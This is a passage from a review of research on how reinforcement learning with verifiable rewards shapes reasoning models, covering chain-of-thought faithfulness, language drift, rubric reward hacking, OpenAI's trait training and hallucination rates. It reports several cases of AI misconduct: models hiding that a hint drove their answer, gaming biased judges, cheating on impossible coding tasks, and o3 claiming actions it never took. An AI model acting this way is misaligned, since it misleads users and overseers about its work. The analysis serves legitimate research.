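Anthropic then tested whether training on verifiable tasks would lead the model to reveal more of its reasoning. The researchers reasoned that a model solving hard problems needs its chain of thought more, so it might put more of its actual reasoning there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and code, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level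 science questions, even with much more training.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether RLVR makes a model more candid, because it follows a single model through training. The model did become more candid, and the improvement spread from mathematics and code to general questions. But the improvement stopped while the model was still failing to mention the hint in about three-quarters of cases or more. Anthropic points out that the multiple-choice questions were easy enough for the model to answer without its chain of thought, so the chain of thought might be more complete on harder tasks.

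A reward that favors wrong answers can make the written reasoning misleading. In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded them for choosing those answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. When a question asked which of four things increases cancer risk and the hint wrongly pointed to fish, a model wrote a long argument that fish was the answer. Someone reading that argument for health advice could not have told that the answer came from the hint.

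Giving one's real reasons is also different from pointing out the weak parts of an argument. Models rewarded for admitting weaknesses in one subject have also done so in others. Song and colleagues' models learned to decline faulty math problems and then declined unanswerable factual questions, and rewards for calibration lowered stated confidence on unfamiliar questions. Neither result shows whether a model would tell the tenant that its advice depends on a clause it hasn't seen.

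### Reasoning that people can't follow

Even an honest chain of thought helps only if its reader can understand it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how RLVR changes the language in which models reason. They call a move away from ordinary human usage "language drift". In one of their examples, a model solving a word problem used "the cost of a dog" to mean the cost of grooming it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English with Chinese, may be another example, though bilingual people also mix languages.

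They measure drift as

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))].

Here π is the model, x is a prompt, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and E averages over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do and grows without limit as the model stops producing things that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model can drift arbitrarily far during RLVR without lowering its reward, which depends only on the final answer. In SFT, the model imitates a fixed set of texts, which limits how far it can drift while its fit to those texts keeps improving.

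Their other main theorem says that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to mean that developers may have to choose between capable models and readable reasoning. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because the measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 30% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people would but gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the reasoning. Its drift on that question is

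0.3 × ln(0.3/ε) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/(1 − ε)).

This equals 0.78 if ε is 1% and 2.15 if ε is 0.01%. As the model approaches perfect accuracy, its drift approaches infinity, even if its reasoning is still ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on a problem most people get wrong, ordinary reasoning followed by a right answer would no longer have its ordinary meaning. That may be true of problems at the frontier of research, but it doesn't show that clear reasoning reduces accuracy on problems that people can solve. Sullivan and Koller didn't test the theorem in experiments.

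To test whether drift occurs in practice, they trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with five runs each of RLVR and SFT per model. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut each chain of thought off at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer from what remained, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

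Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how much each model had to learn, and infer that drift comes with learning something new. The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems and mainly needed to stop writing once it had answered, while the other two had to learn the task itself. Their inference rests on only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting skill. The readers were also small models, which might not follow reasoning that a person would find clear.

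Models from separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models from separate SFT runs, so the reasoning seems to have drifted differently in each run. If that happens in larger models, a developer couldn't rely on a sister model to check a chain of thought. Removing the odd passages may not solve the problem either, since Sullivan and Koller cite work by Jose (2025) in which doing so considerably lowered the performance of released reasoning models.

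Drift can also affect the text meant for the user. Sullivan and Koller quote a line in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means only owners can merge. A programmer can work that out, but a tenant reading a similar sentence about a break clause might not, and would have little reason to suspect that the point was simple.

### Agreeing with the user

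In a request for advice, the user's opinion can act as a hint. Someone who writes that they have almost decided to quit their job has told the model which answer would please them. Writing out its reasoning could help the model resist that hint by bringing up risks such as a lost pension or thin savings, but it could also help the model build a better case for quitting.

The hint experiments give some reason to worry about the second possibility. Anthropic's models wrote long justifications for answers they had taken from a hint. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, a small model trained on arithmetic with suggestions that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion. In both cases, the model had a list of options and training had rewarded following the hint, or the hint came from someone other than the person asking. A conversation about a job has none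 of these features, so the effect there could be much larger or smaller.

Preference rewards may also encourage flattery, since people often like responses that agree with them. The main benchmarks in Bhaskar et al. and Zhang et al. cover chat, writing, instruction following and knowledge, but none is designed to measure flattery. Some of the higher chat scores could therefore come from more agreeable answers.

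An experiment could measure flattery by sending the same request in two versions, one where the user leans toward quitting and one where they lean toward staying. A model that flatters would change its recommendation to match, even though the facts are the same. Running one model with its chain of thought on and off, as Yoon and colleagues did for calibration, would show the effect of the written reasoning. Comparing the model before and after RLVR would show the effect of the training. The two effects could differ, because training could make a model more flattering while reasoning at length makes it less so.

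The researchers could use the same requests to test candor by leaving out a fact on which the advice depends, such as whether the person has another job offer. A specialist would then mark whether the answer mentions the missing fact and whether it changes the recommendation because of it. Counting caveats wouldn't be enough, since an answer with twenty warnings may make it easy to miss the one that should have stopped the person from resigning.

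## Experiments that add rewards for honest and careful conduct

Developers can also use specialists' scores for mentioning a missing fact as training rewards, which lets them reinforce candor on requests that no program can check. Training needs far more scores than specialists can supply, so in practice a language model does the scoring, and the reward again depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

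### When a reference answer still exists

Some questions have a correct answer written by an expert, but in words that a program can't match reliably. These are the easiest questions for a model judge to grade. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends RLVR to them. An early version of the paper, *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025), estimates that only 60.3% of reference answers in real mathematics examinations are single values or expressions that a rule can check easily. Across many subjects, the figure is 45.4%.

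Su and colleagues use a judge that reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The reward is either that verdict or the judge's probability that the answer is right. When given a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o gave nearly the same verdicts, with a kappa above 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on other subjects. Su and colleagues then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to copy 160,000 of Qwen's verdicts.

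The researchers used college examination questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and psychology. In the 2026 version, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the small judge beats Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. That comparison favors the method, because the small model had trained on similar questions and the large one had not. The comparison with rule-based rewards is fairer. As the researchers added more free-form training data, rule-based rewards could make the model worse, while the model judge kept improving it. In the early version, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the small judge's training verdicts and graded the final tests, so a kind of error that model missed would inflate the scores.

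The method makes more questions checkable, such as contract law questions whose answers an examiner has already set. It doesn't cover advice, such as whether a particular tenant should sign, because there is no set answer to check against. The judge also reads only the last line, so the reasoning before it is not scored, as in ordinary RLVR.

### Scoring by rubric

Where no reference answer exists, developers can reward an answer for meeting written criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion k has a weight w, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

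R = [Σ w × g over positive criteria + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w|.

Suppose the rubric for a question about a lease has three items:

- The answer gives the exit fee (+5).
- It warns that local law may limit the fee (+3).
- It claims that the lease allows subletting, which the lease doesn't mention (−4).

An answer that gives the fee, omits the warning and makes no claim about subletting earns a reward of (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. Adding the sentence "Local law may limit this fee" raises the reward to 1, even if the model has no information about that law. Inventing a rule about deposits does not lower the reward, because no item covers deposits.

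Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three stronger models checked the judges' marks but had no influence on training. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

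| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

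The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's marks had leveled off. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted one of two required elements as enough, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

The strong judge didn't solve the problem. In its medical run, the three panel models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

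The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of inclusion items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items it satisfied fell slightly. Answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

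It also complicates the use of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench until the end of training, which Mahmoud and colleagues count as independent support for that judge. But 76% of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward the presence of content, so a longer answer with more errors can score higher on it too.

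### What a model learns from a biased judge

It is hard to trace a model's bad habit to a particular bias in the judge, because real judges have many preferences at once and nobody can observe the true quality of an open-ended answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and added 0.5 to the rubric reward whenever a response contained a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a certain layout, a blessing, or praise of the response itself.

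In six of eight combinations of feature and task, the model learned to produce the feature, and its reward rose while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training on health questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

The model learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in good responses than in poor ones, so training on the good responses probably reinforced the words too. Self-praise was much more common in poor responses. If a judge overvalues caveats, and good medical answers already tend to include them, a model should learn to exploit that bias quickly.

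A benchmark can miss the damage. The self-praising model from the instruction-following task scored lower than the model trained without a bonus on a test of precise instructions (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5), where a model judge compares chat responses. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored the model's new habits. The planted bonus was as large as the cutoff score for counting a task as completed, so ordinary biases probably change a model's behavior more slowly.

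Several methods aim to make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random fraction of the criteria at each training step, so a fixed template no longer earns a reliable score. This can't penalize errors that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to improve the criteria themselves. It found that a poor response could get full marks under rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the request. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a judge for tasks without a checkable answer. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and lowers the reward for excessive length. The model's developers keep these rewards separate from those based on program checks.

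### A small dose of graded conduct

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which tests whether rewarding good conduct in some conversations improves conduct elsewhere. They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote conversations that each test one trait in one of 12 domains, such as law, health or engineering. Each conversation had criteria for what a good response should do and which failures to avoid.

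They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. A baseline model started from the same point and trained on the ordinary mixture alone, with the same amount of computation. OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training, so the ordinary mixture probably includes more than RLVR. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding rewards for conduct to a realistic mixture, but it does not isolate the effect of verifiable rewards.

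In one example, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, while alone at home and asks only for calming films. The baseline model lists films. The trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about tapering off, and then suggests films. No answer key covers this request, but a careful adviser would give the same warning.

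On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The more important test used 53 other evaluations covering deception, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

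Sixteen of the evaluations use data from real ChatGPT-style production traffic, which matters because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. The trait-trained model improved on 14 of the 16, but by only 3.6 points on average. The average over the other 37 must be about 11.5 points. The two groups also differ in subject, so the gap doesn't prove that the model behaved better when it recognized a test, but 3.6 points is the better guide to what users would notice.

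What the reward scored mattered more than the conversations used for training. In a control run, the researchers used the same 5% of data but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven. A small share of training can therefore change conduct that the rest of the mixture doesn't affect, if the reward scores that conduct. Song and colleagues' remedy for lost refusal, which made a tenth of the problems unanswerable, worked in a similar way on a much narrower behavior.

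The error bars reflect variation between test samples but not between training runs, and runs that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently, as the UK AI Security Institute found with reward hacking. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. There is no obvious reason why replacing a twentieth of the ordinary data with conversations about conduct would improve coding that much. Some of the difference may be due to chance in one run, which could also have affected the conduct scores.

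### Training on health alone

For a stricter test of transfer, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% to health conversations and tested the model on subjects other than health. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average improvement of 11.3 points. The table shows four of the evaluations. Higher scores mean better conduct.

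| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | Significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% | yes |
| Not being deceptive in the chain of thought | 59.5% | 66.3% | yes |
| Alignment questions | 94.0% | 98.3% | yes |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% | no |

Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a reward for careful conduct in medical conversations reduced cheating on programming tasks. This is the most informative result in the study, and it surprised them at first. The programming tasks differed from the medical conversations in both subject and format, so the model can't simply have learned to give better medical answers.

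The kind of conduct changed less between training and evaluation than the subject did. A criterion that penalizes an invented medical citation and a test that penalizes a faked solution both concern honesty. The researchers accept that their training traits and evaluations may share such features, and they consider this part of their hypothesis. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty spreads between subjects, not whether it leads to unrelated virtues. The transfer also runs from conversation to code, whereas the usual worry about RLVR concerns transfer from code to conversation. Conduct that spreads easily in one direction may well spread easily in the other, but the experiment doesn't test that.

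The coding result also depends on the measure. In a separate test of whether a monitor could spot misconduct from the chain of thought, the model trained on all domains misbehaved on impossible coding tasks about as often as the baseline (47.3% against 49.7%). But on samples where neither model refused, it scored 36.4% for not cheating on such tasks, against the baseline's 14.5%. The two figures may count different things, and the health-only model may differ from the one trained on all domains. In all three tests, the monitor did at least as well on the trait-trained model as on the baseline, which is some evidence that the model hadn't learned to hide its misconduct.

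In the reverse experiment, the researchers removed all health and science conversations from the 5% of trait data, but not from the ordinary mixture. The model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including ones with rubrics written by physicians. It may have learned medicine from the ordinary mixture and carefulness from the remaining trait conversations. But many of the health tests use rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model with better rubric scores did worse in a comparison without rubrics. Jagadeesh and colleagues report especially large gains in factual accuracy and avoiding errors, perhaps because their criteria also name failures to avoid. A blind comparison would directly test whether physicians also prefer the model's health answers when they don't use a rubric.

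### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Good conduct is of limited use if one sentence in a prompt can undo it. Jagadeesh and colleagues added a persona before each conversation in five health and mental-health evaluations and compared the average scores.

| Persona | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
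| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The helpful persona raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model resisted the harmful instructions in particular rather than becoming harder to steer in general.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which tends to cause emergent misalignment. On two health evaluations, the trait-trained model lost an average of 0.26, almost as much as the comparison model's 0.33. On three broader evaluations it lost only 0.10, against 0.36. But the comparison model in this test had been through no reinforcement learning, and the researchers say they can't rule out that any long reinforcement learning run might make a model's conduct harder to change. Fine-tuning the baseline from the main experiment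 in the same way would separate this explanation from an effect of the trait training.

### Refusals

A model can avoid deception by declining to answer. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. To check whether refusals explain the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the samples that both models answered. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11.0 points on average.

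That average includes seven tests of the traits themselves, which resemble the training data. Those seven average 19.9 points and the other 13 average 6.1. The gains outside the trained traits are also uneven:

| Evaluation | Gain when both models answered |
| --- | --- |
| Medical questions | +7.8 points |
| Deceptive tool use | +7.2 |
| Mental health | +5.4 |
| HealthBench | +1.8 |
| Multimodal deception | +1.1 |
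| Anti-scheming | +0.2 |
| Deception in the chain of thought | −0.3 |

The model gave better health advice, but on scheming and two of the three deception tests, almost all of the improvement came from refusals. This suggests that the model learned to decline suspicious requests more than it learned to be honest while carrying them out. It doesn't show that the training failed, because refusing may be the right response to some of those prompts.

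### Whether the traits share a cause

Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that a few broad tendencies underlie many kinds of good conduct. They looked for signs of this in 13 released OpenAI models, ranking them on each of 33 alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two rankings was 0.107. This is higher than the averages from shuffled scores, which fell between −0.019 and 0.029, but a model's rank on one evaluation barely helps predict its rank on another. Adjusting for general ability lowered the average to 0.063. Even two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and *School of Reward Hacks*, did not correlate strongly.

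The trait score did better, with an average correlation of 0.25 with the other evaluations. Its correlation was 0.85 with OpenAI's internal factuality test and 0.84 with DeceptionBench. A few high correlations among dozens are weak evidence of a common cause when the sample is 13 related models from one company. The training experiment is stronger evidence because it tested the effect of changing the reward. Its results also don't depend on good conduct being a single trait, since each of the 15 rewarded traits could improve a few evaluations.

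Trait scores for released models rose from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). Recent models remained relatively weak on openness to correction and openness about uncertainty. OpenAI trained all three models heavily with reinforcement learning, so more reinforcement learning can coincide with better conduct, but the models also differ in size, data and safety training. OpenAI's researchers chose the traits and built the test, so it favors what the company already considers good conduct.

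Employees of the developer wrote the study, outsiders can't rerun its internal evaluations, and language models grade both the training conversations and many of the tests. If the graders in training and testing both favor cautious wording, a model could improve on dozens of evaluations by writing that way. The control with helpfulness rewards makes it unlikely that the gains come from extra training in general, but it doesn't rule out that they come from cautious wording, because only the trait criteria reward caution.

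As of October 2026, nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication. An open replication would need a model whose training mixture is public, several runs per condition and human experts to grade the advice. It could also use only program-checked mathematics and code for the 95%, which would show how much graded conduct it takes to change a model otherwise trained only on verifiable rewards.

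## Comparisons of released models and reports from use

The public argument about reasoning models and hallucination grew out of a comparison of released models. On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a developer's report on safety tests of a new model. On questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

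### More answers and more errors

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results on two sets of questions. PersonQA asks for public facts about people, and SimpleQA covers many subjects. OpenAI describes both as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the reported rates of right and wrong answers must be shares of all questions, because o1's rates on PersonQA add up to 63% rather than 100%. The remaining questions are probably ones that the model left unanswered. The last two columns of the table assume this.

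| Test and model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Right when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

On PersonQA, o3's answer rate was 29 percentage points higher than o1's. Correct answers rose by 12 points and hallucinations by 17, so about 41% of the extra answers were correct. OpenAI likewise explains that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious an error is. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which penalizes errors more as the confidence target rises, o3 beats o1 if the target is below 41% and loses if it is higher. An employer checking an applicant's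 credentials would probably set it higher.

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because small models know less. It doesn't explain the difference between o1 and o3 and says that more research is needed. OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so the use of RLVR alone can't explain the difference. If RLVR is responsible, the cause must be a change in how OpenAI applied it.

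Outsiders can't investigate much further because PersonQA is an internal test. Willison (2025) wrote in his blog post *21st April 2025* that he had found no further details about the test, and he wondered whether the rise from 0.16 to 0.33 justified dozens of headlines.

In the same system card, o3 guessed less than o1 about photographs, although it guessed more about facts. OpenAI tested whether the models refuse to draw conclusions that a photograph can't support, such as what job a woman in it has. On adversarial versions of these requests, o3 behaved correctly 92% of the time, o1 82% and o4-mini 81%. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models specifically to refuse such requests.

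### Work that o3 hadn't done

The research group Transluce found that, while trying to solve tasks, o3 also claimed to have taken actions it had not, according to *OpenAI's o3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. For someone who relies on a model's work, this may be worse than a wrong date, because a claim to have run a calculation or read a document is a reason to trust the answer, and the reader usually can't check it.

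Transluce hypothesizes that outcome-based training contributes to the problem. If the reward depends only on the result, the model is not penalized for inventing an account of how it reached that result, and training reinforces the invented account along with the rest of a successful attempt.

Interconnects speculates about a more specific mechanism. Training may have rewarded successful tool calls, and the checking software may sometimes have mistaken a made-up call for a real one. A few such rewards would teach the model to keep making calls up. This may have happened with o3, but it can't be the only cause of invented actions, because Yin and colleagues' model invented tools more often after training on school mathematics alone, which involved no tool calls.

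Pretraining could also be responsible, since models learn from text in which people describe work they have usually done. For example, o3 might claim to have spent a weekend reading some documents, which could well be true if a human colleague said it. A reward for pleasing the user explains this example poorly, since most users would rather hear that the reading took half a minute.

If the habit comes from pretraining, it should be common before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a habit that comes from the reward should grow during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's experiment with two copies of an o3-mini model supports the reward explanation, because deception about tools rose under a weak grader and fell under a stricter one. But o3 is a different model, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on it.

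### Reasoning models against their starting points

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family and groups them by how developers trained them. The models answered questions from SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA without access to documents. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly, with the ordinary model first.

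| Training and models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **SFT, then RLVR** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **RLVR without SFT** | | |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
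| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **SFT on a stronger model's reasoning** | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models in the first group improved. In the second group, all three models lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and two also lost accuracy on SimpleQA. Yao and colleagues tested three more models of the third kind, bringing the total to five, and the average of the two scores fell for all of them. They conclude that SFT followed by RLVR reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it.

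The first group is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Only the last of its four pairs compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. The Qwen3 pair is one model with thinking switched on or off, so it measures the effect of thinking, not training. DeepSeek-R1 went through a longer pipeline that included learned preference rewards. The gains are also small, between 0.6 and 4.7 points, and may come simply from letting a model search its memory before it answers.

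The losses in the second group are larger, but false statements don't account for all of them. Yao and colleagues examined the wrong answers of one model from each group and found two faults that the ordinary models never showed. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same bad idea, sometimes until it runs out of space and gives no answer. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the chain of thought. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, one model settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought but gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

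DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. About 15% of those errors involved repetition and 4% a mismatch. Together these faults account for at most about 12 points of accuracy, which could be more than half of the model's 20-point loss. A model stuck in a loop is useless as an adviser, but its user can see that something has gone wrong, unlike a user who receives a fluent false answer.

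Yao and colleagues also tested whether the models had become less well calibrated. They put each question to a model ten times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. By that measure, expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for the GLM model with the full pipeline and rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero. They then trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict which answers would be right, and report that the probes failed for models that had only one stage. That result is doubtful because nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores and were probably copied from the wrong table.

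### The opposite result for R1

At about the same time, Li and Ng (2025) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning model hallucinated far more on all three tests. TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct answer to a question from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for four pairs from their main results.

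| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

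Both studies found that distilling R1's reasoning into a small model makes it less truthful. But the distilled models, which appear in four of Li and Ng's six pairs, learned by SFT. Only R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B had large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. Li and Ng base their conclusion on these six pairs, which exclude the pair of OpenAI models, which improved on every test.

Some of the scores also look like measurement failures. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing would get 50%. A model that had merely lost its knowledge would still score near chance, so this result suggests that the model often gave no answer the scorer could read or made a systematic formatting error.

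The two studies therefore disagree mainly about R1, which gained on Yao and colleagues' tests but lost on Li and Ng's. This may be largely because the tests score answers differently. SimpleQA accuracy counts right answers and treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". TruthfulQA counts untruthful answers and accepts a noncommittal reply as truthful. A model that attempts more questions can therefore gain on the first kind of test and lose on the second. On PersonQA, for example, o3 gave more right answers but also hallucinated more. Tu and colleagues found that R1 attempts more questions than V3.

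The tests also require different skills. A long search through memory may help a model recall an obscure fact but may not help it reject a popular misconception. Neither point explains the result on HaluEval-QA, where the model must choose one of two answers and cannot abstain. Li and Ng read 200 cases in which V3 chose correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to a wrong step in its reasoning.

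Li and Ng also argue mathematically that a 1-or-0 reward causes hallucination. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of a training step is proportional to p(1 − p). This variance shrinks toward zero as p does, although Li and Ng call it extremely high when p is small. The ratio of the variance to the square of the average step does grow as p shrinks. It is (1 − p)/p, which equals 99 when p is 1%. Rare successes therefore do make training noisy, but the noise could just as well slow learning as produce false statements.

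Their other two arguments are also inconclusive. They reason that a model has to vary its answers to find the right one, and that this variety leads to fabrication, but Ma and colleagues expect the same reward to make a model more certain. They also prove that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no correction, as happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. This explains why a falsehood survives training, but not how training would create one.

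### Hallucination after o3

Hallucination rates fell sharply in OpenAI's next generation of models. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured the share of false claims in long factual answers using LongFact, which has one set of questions about concepts and another about specific objects, and FActScore, which breaks a text such as a biography into single facts and checks each one. OpenAI separately reported the rates when the models could browse the web.

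| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore | FActScore with browsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, without thinking | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

On FActScore without browsing, o3's hallucination rate was more than four times that of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and more than six times that of GPT-5 with thinking. So heavy reinforcement learning doesn't determine a model's hallucination rate. OpenAI's trait scores for good conduct also rose between these generations. The charts compare only finished models, so the improvement could come from new rewards, better pretraining data or training aimed directly at factual accuracy.

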